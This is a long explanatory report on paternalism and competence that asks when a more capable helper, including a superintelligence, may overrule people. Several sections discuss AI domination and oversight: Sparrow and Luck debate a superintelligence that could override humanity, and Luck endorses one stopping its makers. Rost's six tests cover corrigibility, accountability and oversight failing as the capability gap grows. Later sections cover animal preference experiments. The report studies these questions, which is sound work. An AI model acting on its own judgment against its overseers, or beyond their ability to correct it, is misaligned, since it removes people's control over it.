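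Doctors in the United States widely use a four-part test to judge whether a patient is competent to make a decision. The patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to them, and reason about their options. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, think the test is too demanding. They describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia who takes pride in helping others. He could join an early trial of an experimental drug, but however often people tell him that the trial is a study of what the drug does to the body, he remains convinced that it will cure him. It seems right that he shouldn't make this decision alone. But Medhi has also given blood for years and wants to carry on. When a nurse offers him the option of giving plasma instead, he can't remember the difference long enough to compare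 the two. He therefore fails the four-part test for giving blood as well, which seems absurd.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska suggests a less demanding standard, the capacity to value. Roughly, you value something if you think you are right to want it, your self-worth depends on it, and it matters to you apart from how it would make you feel. Medhi clearly values helping people. But if competence requires only the capacity to value, he can also decide to join the drug trial.

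Bromwich and Millum avoid both results by separating two rights that usually go together. One is the power to permit others to do things that would otherwise wrong you, such as putting a needle in your arm, and they think the capacity to value is enough for this. The other is the right not to have people overrule you for your own good. This requires the capacity to be responsible for your decisions, which takes considerably more ability. Medhi could therefore agree to give blood, but his carers could still keep him out of the trial.

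Neither capacity depends on how clever other people are, so someone who can be responsible for their decisions today could still be responsible for them if much cleverer people came along. This supports Gentzel's position, at least for the decisions people make now. But an enhanced society might present ordinary adults with choices as far beyond them as the drug trial is beyond Medhi. If so, they might lose the right to make those choices while keeping the right to decide where to live and whom to marry.

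There may be fewer such choices than one would expect. Few patients understand how their medicines work, but doctors still let them decide, and describe the options in terms the patient cares about, such as pain, time in hospital and the chance of dying. Medhi forgets even a simple explanation and so can't use it, but most adults can. A helper clever enough to know which treatment is best ought to be good at explaining what each would mean for the patient.

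The threshold view has a more serious problem in practice. According to *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2016), people normally set a higher standard of competence when the risk is greater. A doctor might accept a confused patient's refusal of a flu vaccine but not her refusal of a transfusion that would save her life. A more intelligent helper estimating the risk will foresee dangers that nobody else has noticed. If each danger raises the standard, the helper will judge people competent to make fewer and fewer decisions, and the threshold view would work much like the relative view.

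### Schrag's explorer

The philosopher Francis Schrag opened a 1977 article with an eighteenth-century Flemish explorer's report on a society called the Namuh. One class ruled over another, sometimes harshly, though the two often seemed fond of each other. The rulers told the explorer that their subjects couldn't choose what was best for themselves, and sometimes needed pain and deprivation for their souls to grow. The rulers also said that they eventually emancipated their subjects, but the explorer saw this happen only once in two months.

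Schrag thinks almost any modern moral philosopher would condemn this society. He then reveals that he made it up, that "Namuh" is "human" backwards, and that the two classes are adults and children. He wanted readers to notice how much they rely on the difference between them, and to ask what that difference is.

He looked for a characteristic that appears fairly suddenly, arrives at about the age when the law starts treating people as adults, and is relevant to running your own life. Walking and talking are relevant, but most children do both competently by six. Puberty comes closer to the right age, but being able to reproduce doesn't make anyone a better judge of their own interests. The ability to make rational decisions is relevant, but it develops so gradually that nothing distinguishes 21 from 11 or 31. The psychologist Jean Piaget identified a more precise stage of logical reasoning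 that begins at about twelve, but many adults may never reach it, and some who do are very bad at acting on their conclusions. Earning a living also fails as a test, because a child model might earn plenty and a sick adult nothing.

Schrag concluded that people restrict children because children would often choose badly, and that the same reasoning could extend to adults. Farsighted people might foresee that other adults will regret what they eat or how they plan their families, just as parents foresee that a child will regret leaving school. He still recommended keeping a firm line between children and adults, though perhaps at age fourteen or fifteen. He admitted that the line might be a kind of noble lie, but one that everybody would believe for their own good.

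Schrag may have given up too early on finding a difference between children and adults. He shows that no single characteristic separates them, but several that develop together might, such as experience, self-control and some knowledge of one's own tastes. The line would still be vague, but so is the line between a village and a town. A parent who insists on school is also preparing a child to grow up and make their own decisions, whereas the enhanced would be restricting ordinary adults for life.

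His own reason for keeping the line was practical. He thought nobody suitable was available to act as a parent to adults, and that anyone who tried would probably exploit them, since they would lack a parent's natural sympathy. This was a good reason in 1977, when all the candidates were human, but it doesn't apply to the imaginary helper, which is assumed to be wise and kind.

### Experts and bosses

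In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) uses the term "competence gap" for the kind of difference that can justify overruling people for their own good. He thinks a difference in competence justifies this only if the person also falls below some level of competence, as on the threshold view, and interfering prevents sufficiently serious mistakes.

Estlund then asks whether the same is true in politics, where an epistocracy would give more voting power to people who make better decisions. If you choose your own lunch badly, you are the main person who suffers, but when you vote on a speed limit, you are helping to coerce other drivers. He argues that your claim to a share of power over other people is much weaker than your claim to run your own life, so a gap in competence might override it more easily.

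Democracy's compensating advantage is that nobody has legal power over you that you don't also have over them. Estlund takes seriously the idea that people have a right to this symmetry, which an epistocracy lacks. But almost everyone accepts one limit on voting based on competence, the exclusion of children. Estlund argues that defenders of democracy therefore have to explain why the standard for voting should be no higher than it is, though he doesn't say they will fail.

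Whether a highly capable helper has a right to decide therefore depends partly on what it is deciding. If it wants to choose your diet, your right to run your own life protects you, because you are a competent adult. If it wants to set speed limits, your competence is a weaker defence, because your mistakes could kill someone else.

Estlund coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has authority because they know better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, illustrates it with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with a little information. But even with a perfect forecast, a judge would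 still have to decide how much weight to give to punishing the offender's past crime and how much to preventing future ones.

An argument from expertise to authority can sometimes succeed if it has an extra premise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone has authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by using your own judgement. If you are lost in fog and want to get off a mountain, you should do what the guide tells you, whether or not you understand why. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, so someone who could choose a better husband for you than you could would still have no authority over whom you married.

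On Raz's account, a very capable helper has some authority, but it is limited. It applies more to how you pursue your goals than to which goals you have, and it requires some way to tell that you would do better by obeying. With a mountain guide, for example, you can ask how many clients have returned safely.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato proposed that a small class of wise people, the guardians, should govern everyone else. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave one of the most thorough modern replies in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would need to know what is good for people, want to bring it about, and have the technical knowledge to succeed. He thought no identifiable group of people had ever met these requirements or was likely to.

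Some of his reasons depend on human weaknesses. Human experts know a lot about a few subjects, while most political decisions involve many. People with unchecked power also tend to use it for themselves. An AI system might know every subject, and the helper we are imagining has no wish to enrich itself. Rost therefore thinks that the deeper case against guardians would have to succeed without these arguments if the guardian were a superintelligence.

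Dahl also argued that political decisions are rarely just technical, because they involve weighing one good thing against another. An engineer can tell you how much it would cost to make power cuts half as common, but not whether that would be worth the money. A superintelligence could do better only if there is a correct answer. If that answer depends on what people care about, the superintelligence would still have to learn what they care about from them.

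Another difficulty is that the people who choose the guardians are by assumption worse judges than the guardians themselves, and this problem grows as the guardians become more capable. Patients manage a similar problem with doctors because they can check qualifications, ask around and go elsewhere if the treatment isn't working. Dahl pointed out that trusting a doctor in this way is very different from giving up the right to leave. If a superintelligence ruled permanently, people would have to identify the right one in advance, with nobody of similar ability to ask and no way to reverse the choice.

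Dahl also thought that people develop by governing themselves, because they learn to take responsibility and to consider others' interests. That is true however good the guardians are. A tutor who does all your homework will get you better marks, but you won't learn any mathematics. This argument supports leaving people some important decisions, though not necessarily all of them, since you can learn a great deal from running your own life without working out the correct dose of your medicine.

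### Kind masters

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relied on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks freedom requires more than the absence of interference. On Pettit's view, a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider holds the reins. One party dominates another, on this account, to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices and the other doesn't control that power.

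Sparrow says the same about a superintelligence that could stop us doing whatever we wanted but chose not to. It might consult us before acting, as a good government does, but we couldn't overthrow it if it stopped listening, as citizens can overthrow a government. He thinks we would not be free even if the machine were certain never to want to harm us, because it could still harm us if it did want to. To leave us free, its makers would have to make it incapable of wanting to, and Sparrow doubts that they could. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

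Luck (2024) replied to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* that God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is more powerful than any superintelligence and impossible to overthrow. If Sparrow is right, we should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, however good he would be. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, but Nagel wrote that he hopes there is no God, and suspected that his discomfort with such an authority was not unusual.

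Luck proposes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons. He describes a future in which humans have become decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. They succeed if their superintelligence is unable to act against their interests, but if it is able to, it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is clearly better, even though the superintelligence dominates humanity.

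Luck is surely right about that, but the example doesn't show that anyone may dominate us for our own good, because the superintelligence steps in to save the aliens. Even Mill, who opposed nearly all paternalism towards adults, thought that society could use force to prevent harm to others. Luck's other main example does concern the good of those being controlled. He cites Anca Gheaus's argument that children need intimacy and adequate care, which parents can't provide without some power to dominate them. But he accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. His examples therefore show that domination can be acceptable when it protects others or people who can't look after themselves, but not that it is acceptable to dominate a competent adult who is about to make a mistake.

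Sparrow's position also has a weakness. If a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, a civilisation of benevolent aliens could make us unfree merely by having ships fast enough to reach us. Luck thinks it would be strange to hope that no such civilisation exists. Sparrow could reply that the aliens do make us less free, but that this is a small loss because they are so unlikely to come. He would then have to say how bad it is to be dominated by a superintelligence that is equally unlikely to interfere.

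Estlund points out that on Pettit's definition, two people beyond the reach of any law can dominate each other. Citizens of a democracy are also subject to laws that none of them individually controls, but few people think this makes them slaves. Being a pet seems objectionable because the owner has all the power. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on the machine's power rather than its intelligence. A chess program can be much better than you at chess and still have no power over you. Sparrow assumes, as many writers on superintelligence do, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If that is wrong, and you can dismiss the machine whenever you like, it isn't your master.

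### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a case in which people do try to keep that control. In it, a superintelligence has a limited role in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Humans can override or dismiss it, they must periodically vote to keep it, and it really is trying to do its job. Rost applies six tests drawn mostly from political theory. He calls a failure structural if it results from the gap in ability and would persist no matter how people set up the arrangement.

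| Test | What it asks | Result when the gap is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people demand explanations and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
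| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

He claims that with a superintelligence, several of these safeguards would fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint a new one. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses, but they all depend on legislators being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. A superintelligence's overseers might be unable to tell whether a good result was its doing, whether its explanation made sense or whether replacing it would help.

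This is a good reason not to be reassured by a long list of safeguards. But "four structural failures out of six" is less decisive than it sounds, partly because Rost counts a gap as extreme once the overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Checks that rely on their evaluation will then fail by definition. The tests don't show how large a gap has to be before that happens, which is what we would like to know.

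The failure of resilience also has little to do with ability. It arises because Rost imagines a single system, and a country that depended on a single human official would have the same problem. He acknowledges that several systems checking each other might do better.

Rost argues that a superintelligence would lack legitimacy because it would reason in ways no human could follow, and that it would lose its advantage if it had to stick to reasoning we could follow. It would probably lose some of its advantage, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the best timetable for a national railway is extremely difficult, but anyone with enough patience can confirm that no two trains are on the same stretch of track at once. A system could be far more capable than people and still give them reasons they could check, at least for problems of this kind. It is harder to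 see how people would check a claim that a policy will make their grandchildren happier.

The argument about subsidiarity is more convincing, and it doesn't require an extreme gap in ability. Suppose the system does well at monitoring treaties. Legislators sensibly give it another task, and then another, following the proper procedure each time. Eventually they have handed over most of government without deciding to. Someone who lets an assistant handle her bills, then her diary and then her correspondence could lose control of her life in the same way.

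Rost considers the objection that his tests were bound to give a negative result because they come from theories about humans governing humans. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to anything else. His better reply is that the failures reveal the theories' assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

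He goes too far in suggesting that superintelligence would be the first case to break this assumption. Adults already have authority over babies and animals, and neither can follow the reasons for what happens to them. A dog can't judge whether its vet is competent, but other vets can, and a professional body can strike a bad vet off the register. These checks work because the people who run them understand as much as the vet does. Other AI systems might be able to oversee a superintelligence for us similarly, if we had some reason to trust them. They might well prevent it from mistreating us, but their oversight wouldn't give us a say in its decisions, just as the checks on vets don't give a dog a say in its treatment.

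## Experiments in which animals choose for themselves

Scientists have found ways to give animals a small say in how people house them. In a preference test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which it takes. The first such test to address a dispute about farm animals followed a report in which experts had tried to work out what hens needed without testing what hens preferred.

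### Hens and wire floors

In *Animal Machines* (1964), Ruth Harrison described how Britain's new intensive farms treated their animals, and the government appointed a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell to investigate. As Fraser and Matthews recount in *Preference and Motivation Testing* (1997), the committee objected to cage floors of "chicken wire", a thin hexagonal netting, because it thought "the bird's foot is not well adapted to grip" it. The committee recommended a heavy rectangular metal mesh instead.

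The committee acknowledged that it had little evidence for its standards. According to Hansard (1966), the official record of the British Parliament, the agriculture minister reported that the standards rested on the committee's own judgements of the animals' interests. No scientific findings could support those judgements, and the committee expected that some might soon need revision. The minister declined to turn most of the housing standards into law, partly because farmers might spend heavily on new equipment and then find that the standards had changed.

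Brambell (1967), in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, argued that we have to judge an animal's suffering much as we judge another person's, by analogy with our own. He was angry with people who wanted to delay reform until someone had measured the suffering objectively, since no parent would wait for a measurement before helping a child. That is a good reply to people who are stalling, but analogy is a poor guide to how a wire floor feels to a hen, because her feet are different from ours.

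In 1973 B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black tested the committee's advice. They kept hens in cages with two sections, put a different floor in each, and recorded how long the birds spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they slightly favoured the chicken wire that the committee had rejected.

Hughes and Black did not show that chicken wire is good for hens, because a hen can't compare what two floors will do to her feet over a year. A weak preference is also hard to interpret. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When researchers put the two drinks at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze, the same mice went to each end equally often and hardly drank anything. Hughes and Black's hens may also have had preferences about flooring that the test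 didn't detect. Still, the committee had been confident enough about hens' feet to recommend a change, and the first test of hens' preferences did not support it.

People may also have overestimated the importance of grip for perches. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment that made hens choose between a low perch they could wrap their feet around and a high grid they could not. The hens chose the grid, so height apparently mattered much more to them than grip.

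### Cage size against flooring

Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, used preference tests to find out whether hens disliked battery cages, and reported the results in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977). She first gave hens free access to a battery cage and a larger pen with wood shavings on the floor. To her surprise, they showed no preference. She then put hens in a maze where turning one way led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other way led to five minutes in an outdoor run. This time they tended to choose the run. Dawkins suggested that the cage and the pen, both indoors, may not have seemed very different to the birds.

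In her next experiments, Dawkins made hens choose between two things they liked. Hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire, but *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978) reports that they chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. She then made the small cage smaller. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981) reports that hens would enter cages in which they could hardly turn around if that was the only way to reach litter, loose material they can scratch and bathe in.

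If Dawkins's hens were typical, a farmer who could not afford to give hens much more space could still improve their lives considerably by changing the floor of their battery cages. A person looking at such a cage would probably notice first how cramped it is.

*Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) found the opposite ranking, with hens giving litter a low priority compared with a larger cage. These hens had to peck a key to enlarge the cage, whereas Dawkins's walked into the cage they wanted. Fraser and Matthews point out that hens naturally peck to get food and walk to get somewhere new, so it is unclear whether pecking a key fairly measures how much a hen wants space. But this objection doesn't explain why the hens that had to peck seemed to want space more.

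Other evidence suggests that space does matter. Nicol confined hens for a month or two and found that when she released them, they stretched and flapped far more than usual, as if the urge had built up. But Faure (1994) concluded in *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens* that some hens or groups of hens may prefer a small cage.

A helper can learn from such differences because hens don't choose at random. Nicol and her colleagues repeatedly offered individual hens pairs of environments with different arrangements for foraging, perching and nesting. Different birds preferred different environments, but each bird tended to pick her favourite at least five times out of six. A hen that preferred A to B and B to C also usually preferred A to C, which suggests she was judging all three by the same standard. Even a helper who knew everything about the average hen would still have to let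 each bird choose to find out which environment she wanted.

### Measuring how much an animal wants something

A simple preference test doesn't show how much a choice matters. Duncan (2005), in *Science-based assessment of animal welfare*, gives the examples of people who always choose tea over coffee but would be no worse off if they had to drink coffee, and of someone who always asks for an injection in the arm rather than the buttock but would prefer not to have one at all.

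Dawkins's solution was to compare one want with another that we understand better. She trained hens to choose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter, then varied how long they had gone without eating. From their choices she estimated that the hens wanted to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat after three hours without food. A helper still has to decide how serious three hours without food is for a hen, but most people have some idea of how it feels to eat a meal three hours late.

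She also borrowed from economics. When prices rise, people keep buying nearly as much bread, but many skip the cinema. A demand test applies this idea to animals, with work in place of money. The researchers first teach the animal that pressing a lever or pushing through a heavy door leads to something it might want. They then increase the work required in steps and record how much the animal obtains at each step.

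Suppose that a hamster can push through one door to reach food and another to reach a toy tunnel, and that we quadruple the weight of both doors:

| Weight of door | Visits to food per day | Visits to tunnel per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 20 | 20 |
| 400 g | 18 | 5 |

With light doors, the hamster seems to value the two equally. With heavy doors, it hardly cuts down on food but gives up most of its trips to the tunnel. Economists summarise this as the price elasticity of demand:

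elasticity = change in log(visits) ÷ change in log(price)

For food, the elasticity is log(18/20) ÷ log(400/100), or about −0.08. For the tunnel, it is log(5/20) ÷ log(400/100), or −1. The closer the elasticity is to zero, the less the animal cuts back when the good becomes harder to get, and the more the good resembles a necessity rather than a luxury.

*Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which mice had to press a switch to reach a running wheel or a system of tunnels. As access took more effort, they visited the tunnels less often but used the wheel as much as before. Someone who reasoned from how mice live in the wild would probably have expected them to work harder for the tunnels.

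Demand tests can also measure how much an animal dislikes something. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* (Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which mice could poke a sensor with their noses once to drink bitter quinine solution, or more times to drink plain water. The number of pokes required for water rose by one each day. When the researchers decided they had learned enough and ended the experiment after 64 days, ten of the twelve mice were still poking the sensor 64 times for ten seconds of plain water.

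Elasticity can be a misleading measure of value when an animal changes its habits instead of giving up what it wants. If your supermarket moved ten miles away, you would go less often and buy more each time, but you would need just as much food. Similarly, an animal that has to push open a heavy door may make fewer visits and stay longer each time. Researchers therefore often use several measures of value.

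### Mink and the swimming pool

The best-known demand test concerns fur farming. Farmers keep American mink in wire cages about 90 cm long and 40 cm wide, with a nest box, food and drinking water. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and hunt partly by swimming. Opponents of fur farming say the cages must be frustrating, while defenders reply that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, so they must have adapted.

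Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested this by offering 16 farm-raised mink things that the farms didn't provide. Each mink lived alone in an ordinary farm cage with access to seven extra compartments:

- a pool of water 20 cm deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel
- a changing supply of unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones
- a second nest, made of hay
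- toys, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to show how much the mink valued the extra space itself

The mink had to push through one-way doors to enter the compartments. The researchers used six door weights, from zero to 1.25 kg, for a week each, and recorded every visit. They calculated four measures of value: elasticity, the total effort the mink spent on each compartment, the heaviest door they would push to reach it (the reservation price), and the consumer surplus. The surplus is roughly how much more a buyer would have been willing to pay than they had to. If you would pay £5 for a swim that costs £2, your surplus is £3. The mink's pool came first on all four measures.

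The researchers then blocked access to some of the compartments for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in the urine of 14 of the mink. According to the manuscript of the study, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, cortisol rose by 33.8% when the mink could not reach the pool and by 50.0% when they had no food. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment.

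Mason and colleagues concluded that the mink's response to losing the pool was indistinguishable from their response to losing food. The statistics in the manuscript don't support this. They report a t statistic of 2.47 for the difference between the two rises in cortisol and call it not significant. With 14 animals, a value that high would normally count as significant, and they treat 2.45 as significant in another comparison. Either the statistic or the conclusion that the difference wasn't significant appears to be wrong. If the statistic is correct, losing the pool raised the mink's cortisol, but less than losing food did.

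The cortisol may not be a pure measure of distress either. Mink whose cortisol rose more when the researchers blocked the pool also tended to become more active, and cortisol helps fuel activity. Kahnau and Habedank note in their review that animals also produce more hormones like cortisol while mating, which nobody regards as a sign of suffering. But a mink that paces because it can't get to its pool may well be both active and frustrated.

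The comparison with the hay nest is also weaker than it looks. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, note that mink in another study spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths, yet Mason's mink worked much harder for the pool. Part of the reason may be that time is a poor measure of importance. Most people spend longer asleep than eating, but would mind missing a day's meals more than losing an hour's sleep. Mason's mink also had an ordinary nest box in their home cage, so they still had somewhere to sleep when they lost the hay nest, but had nowhere else to swim when they lost the pool. The experiment therefore shows that mink want a pool more than a second nest, but not that they want it more than their only nest.

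### Do mink miss what they have never had?

Seven years later, one of the three authors, Jonathan Cooper, co-wrote a review that drew a more cautious conclusion. In *To swim or not to swim*, Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) agreed that most mink will work hard for a bath, although some never use one. But mink that had never had a bath did not consistently show more signs of frustration, such as repetitive pacing, than mink that had one. Taking a bath away from mink used to one could cause stress, at least for a short time.

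Vinke and colleagues concluded that swimming is probably not an innate need. They think access to a pool creates the desire for it, an idea they take from research on drug addiction. If so, Mason's mink were stressed because they had lost a pool they had come to enjoy or crave, and a mink on a fur farm never experiences that loss.

If the review is right, it weakens the claim that farmed mink are frustrated because they can't swim. But whether they lose anything by never swimming still depends on the theory of well-being. On a desire theory that counts only actual desires, a mink that has never seen a pool has no unsatisfied desire for one. According to hedonism, a mink that would have enjoyed a swim every day has missed a great deal of pleasure, even if it doesn't know it. The orphan monk raises the same problem, since he has never pictured life as a gardener.

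A demand test can't settle this, because it measures how much an animal wants something, not how much pleasure it gets. The two usually go together, but an animal addicted to Parfit's drug, which causes a strong craving and gives no pleasure, would work hard for it in a demand test. To show that the pool differs from the drug, researchers would need evidence that mink enjoy swimming as well as want to swim.

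Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) wrote the European Food Safety Authority's opinion on fur farming in the European Union, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. They list the lack of open water among the things that restrict mink's movement and prevent them from exploring and foraging. They conclude that farmers cannot prevent or substantially reduce either problem in the cages they use now. The cages are also too small, too low and too bare, so the opinion doesn't depend on swimming alone.

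The opinion and the 2008 review disagree partly about what a need is. Vinke and colleagues say an animal needs to perform a behaviour if it must do so whatever its surroundings, even when its bodily needs are met. Nielsen and colleagues require only that the animal is motivated to do something and is worse off in some way if it can't. On that broader definition, a desire that a mink acquires by trying a pool could count as a need. A farmer who never provides a pool would prevent that desire, and so leave no such need unmet, but would still have to explain why it is good for the mink not to know what a pool is like.

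### Lame chickens and painkillers

Choices can also reveal feelings that are hard to see. Farmers have bred broilers, chickens raised for meat, to grow so fast that many become lame. An observer can't easily tell from the way a lame bird walks whether it is in pain or merely awkward because its breast is too heavy for its legs.

In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy broiler chickens two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, after giving the birds a chance to learn the difference between them. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet.

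If the drugged feed had just tasted better, the healthy birds should have eaten as much of it as the lame ones did. The most natural explanation is that the lame birds were in pain and had noticed that one colour of feed made them feel better. They didn't need to know what carprofen was or why their legs hurt, only to connect the colour of a meal with how they felt afterwards. An animal in pain that could not make that connection might look as if it felt none.

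### When a choice is a poor guide

The same kind of bird can choose badly. The parents of broilers inherit the huge appetite that breeders selected for, and Duncan reports that if farmers let them eat as much as they like, they become obese, fall ill more often and breed less successfully. Cows will choose red clover over ryegrass even though the clover can give them bloat, a dangerous build-up of gas. An animal's choice reflects how it feels now, and Duncan thinks the person responsible for the animal has to consider the long-term risks, since it can't.

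Here a more intelligent helper has an advantage, as it does with parents who put babies to sleep on their fronts. But the helper can know about the risk and still not know what to do. Farmers severely restrict the food of broilers' parents to prevent obesity, which leaves the birds very hungry. Somebody has to compare constant hunger with a higher chance of disease, and the birds' willingness to work for food is some of the best evidence of how bad the hunger is. It would be better to breed chickens with smaller appetites, so that nobody had to make the comparison.

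Animals can also be wrong about what they are getting. Many like saccharin, which tastes as if it contains energy but doesn't, and others like alcohol. A human who gave a rat unlimited saccharin because the rat had pressed a lever for it would be respecting the rat's choice, but the rat might have pressed for sugar if it had known the difference.

Even a sensible choice may apply only to the moment when the animal made it. Fraser and Matthews report that an early attempt to find out whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave very inconsistent results. Later experiments showed that the answer depends on the circumstances. Pigs like straw for rooting in but hardly care about it while they are eating from a feeder. They like to lie on it in cool weather and avoid it in warm weather, and sows want it much more just before they give birth.

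The equipment can also affect which option animals choose. In one experiment, sows about to give birth preferred a narrow stall, while in another they strongly preferred a wide one. The stalls in the first experiment had solid sides and open ends, so the narrow one may have felt more sheltered. Sows could also walk straight through these stalls, whereas those in the second experiment had to back out, which is easier with more room. The sows in both experiments may have wanted shelter and an easy exit, and not cared about width itself.

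Past experience is harder to deal with because it affects every animal. Caged hens at first tended to choose a cage over Dawkins's outdoor run, but they changed their minds after a few minutes in the run. Sows used to concrete strongly preferred it to metal and plastic floors, and the preference weakened only after they had lived with all of them for several weeks. A researcher who had stopped on the first day would have concluded that the sows needed concrete.

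The same problem affects what may be the earliest example of the method. In an appendix to the Brambell report, the zoologist W. H. Thorpe suggested that scientists might "ask" animals where they would rather live. He described African buffalo that had been captured in Kenya, kept in paddocks, and released in Nairobi National Park in 1964. At nightfall they came back and tried to get into their old paddocks. Because the buffalo had experienced both places, Thorpe thought it fair to say that they preferred the paddocks. But they had only just arrived in the park, which smelled of lions, and they might have chosen differently after a year there.

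These problems are reasons to run better tests, for example by giving animals weeks to get used to the options, repeating the experiment with different equipment, and checking the results against the animals' health. Nicol's group found that hens in environments they preferred were calmer, preened more and had lower levels of stress, so their choices matched other signs of their welfare. A committee that recommends a floor based on its beliefs about hens' feet can also be wrong, and without a test it can't find out.

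### The value of choosing

So far, this report has treated animals' choices as a source of information. Some experiments suggest that choosing also has value for the animal itself, so that it would lose something even if a helper could predict its choice perfectly and simply provide what it would have chosen.

Englund and Cronin describe an experiment in which monkeys had a set of computer tasks to complete. A monkey could select one icon to choose the order of the tasks or another to let the computer decide. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer used the same order they had picked before, so they were not choosing in order to get a better result. In related work, capuchin monkeys performed better on tasks when they had chosen the order themselves.

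The monkeys may have learned from the rest of their lives that choosing usually brings better results, and kept choosing when it no longer did. Their preference would then be a sensible habit rather than a sign that they enjoy choosing. However, control seems to affect animals' bodies as well as their habits. In another experiment, monkeys that could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a lever had about as much cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys that could not stop it had more.

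An option can help even an animal that rarely uses it. Polar bears in a zoo paced less and played together more when keepers gave them access to private dens, though the bears spent only about 2% more time in the dens than before. Perhaps they benefited from being able to get away when they wanted to. A helper that measured only their time inside might have concluded that the dens did little for them.

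Most of this research is on primates, and Englund and Cronin acknowledge that nobody knows how much choice is best for most animals, or whether too much would overwhelm them. People can find a very long menu tiring, and hens might too. But if other animals resemble the monkeys even slightly, a helper that always picks the right option for an animal still harms its well-being in one way, by taking away the choice, whether or not the animal has a right to decide.

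The people who run these experiments still decide which options the animals get. A mink can't choose a pool if nobody has thought to offer one, which is one reason why Duncan recommends offering animals as wide a range of options as possible. A more intelligent experimenter might think of better options than a pool, realise sooner why two sets of sows chose differently, and predict which choices would lead to disease. Mason and colleagues needed a lot of ingenuity to design the doors and work out four measures of value. But they couldn't calculate those measures until the mink had pushed the doors, and a much cleverer experimenter would have needed the same data.

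## Studies of how well people read animals' feelings and needs

Very few animals take part in experiments where they push weighted doors to show how much they want something. Most depend on people to tell by looking whether they are hungry, frightened or in pain, and pet owners tend to be confident that they can do this. To check whether an owner has misread a dog, a researcher needs some other way of knowing how the dog feels, and only some studies have had one.

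### Judging a dog by what is around it

In 2025 Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University published two studies of how people read dogs. For the first, Molinaro filmed her father with his dog Oliver. Some scenes were meant to please Oliver, such as praise or a treat, and others to upset him, such as a mild telling-off or the arrival of a vacuum cleaner. According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, 400 students watched the footage both as filmed and with everything except Oliver blacked out. Their average ratings separated the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones only when they could see the whole scene.

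Another 513 students watched clips edited to put Oliver's reaction to one thing into a scene containing something else. In one pair, described in ASU News' *Think you understand your dog*, viewers said Oliver was agitated when he seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when he made the same movements in front of his leash. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that most of the students thought they were judging by the dog's behaviour.

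The blacked-out clips are weak evidence that people misread dogs, because nobody knows what Oliver felt. If he didn't much mind the vacuum cleaner, the students who saw no difference between his good and bad moments may have been right. The doctored clips are stronger evidence, because Molinaro put different backgrounds behind the same footage of Oliver. His feelings in that footage were the same whatever the background, so viewers who gave it opposite ratings can't all have been right.

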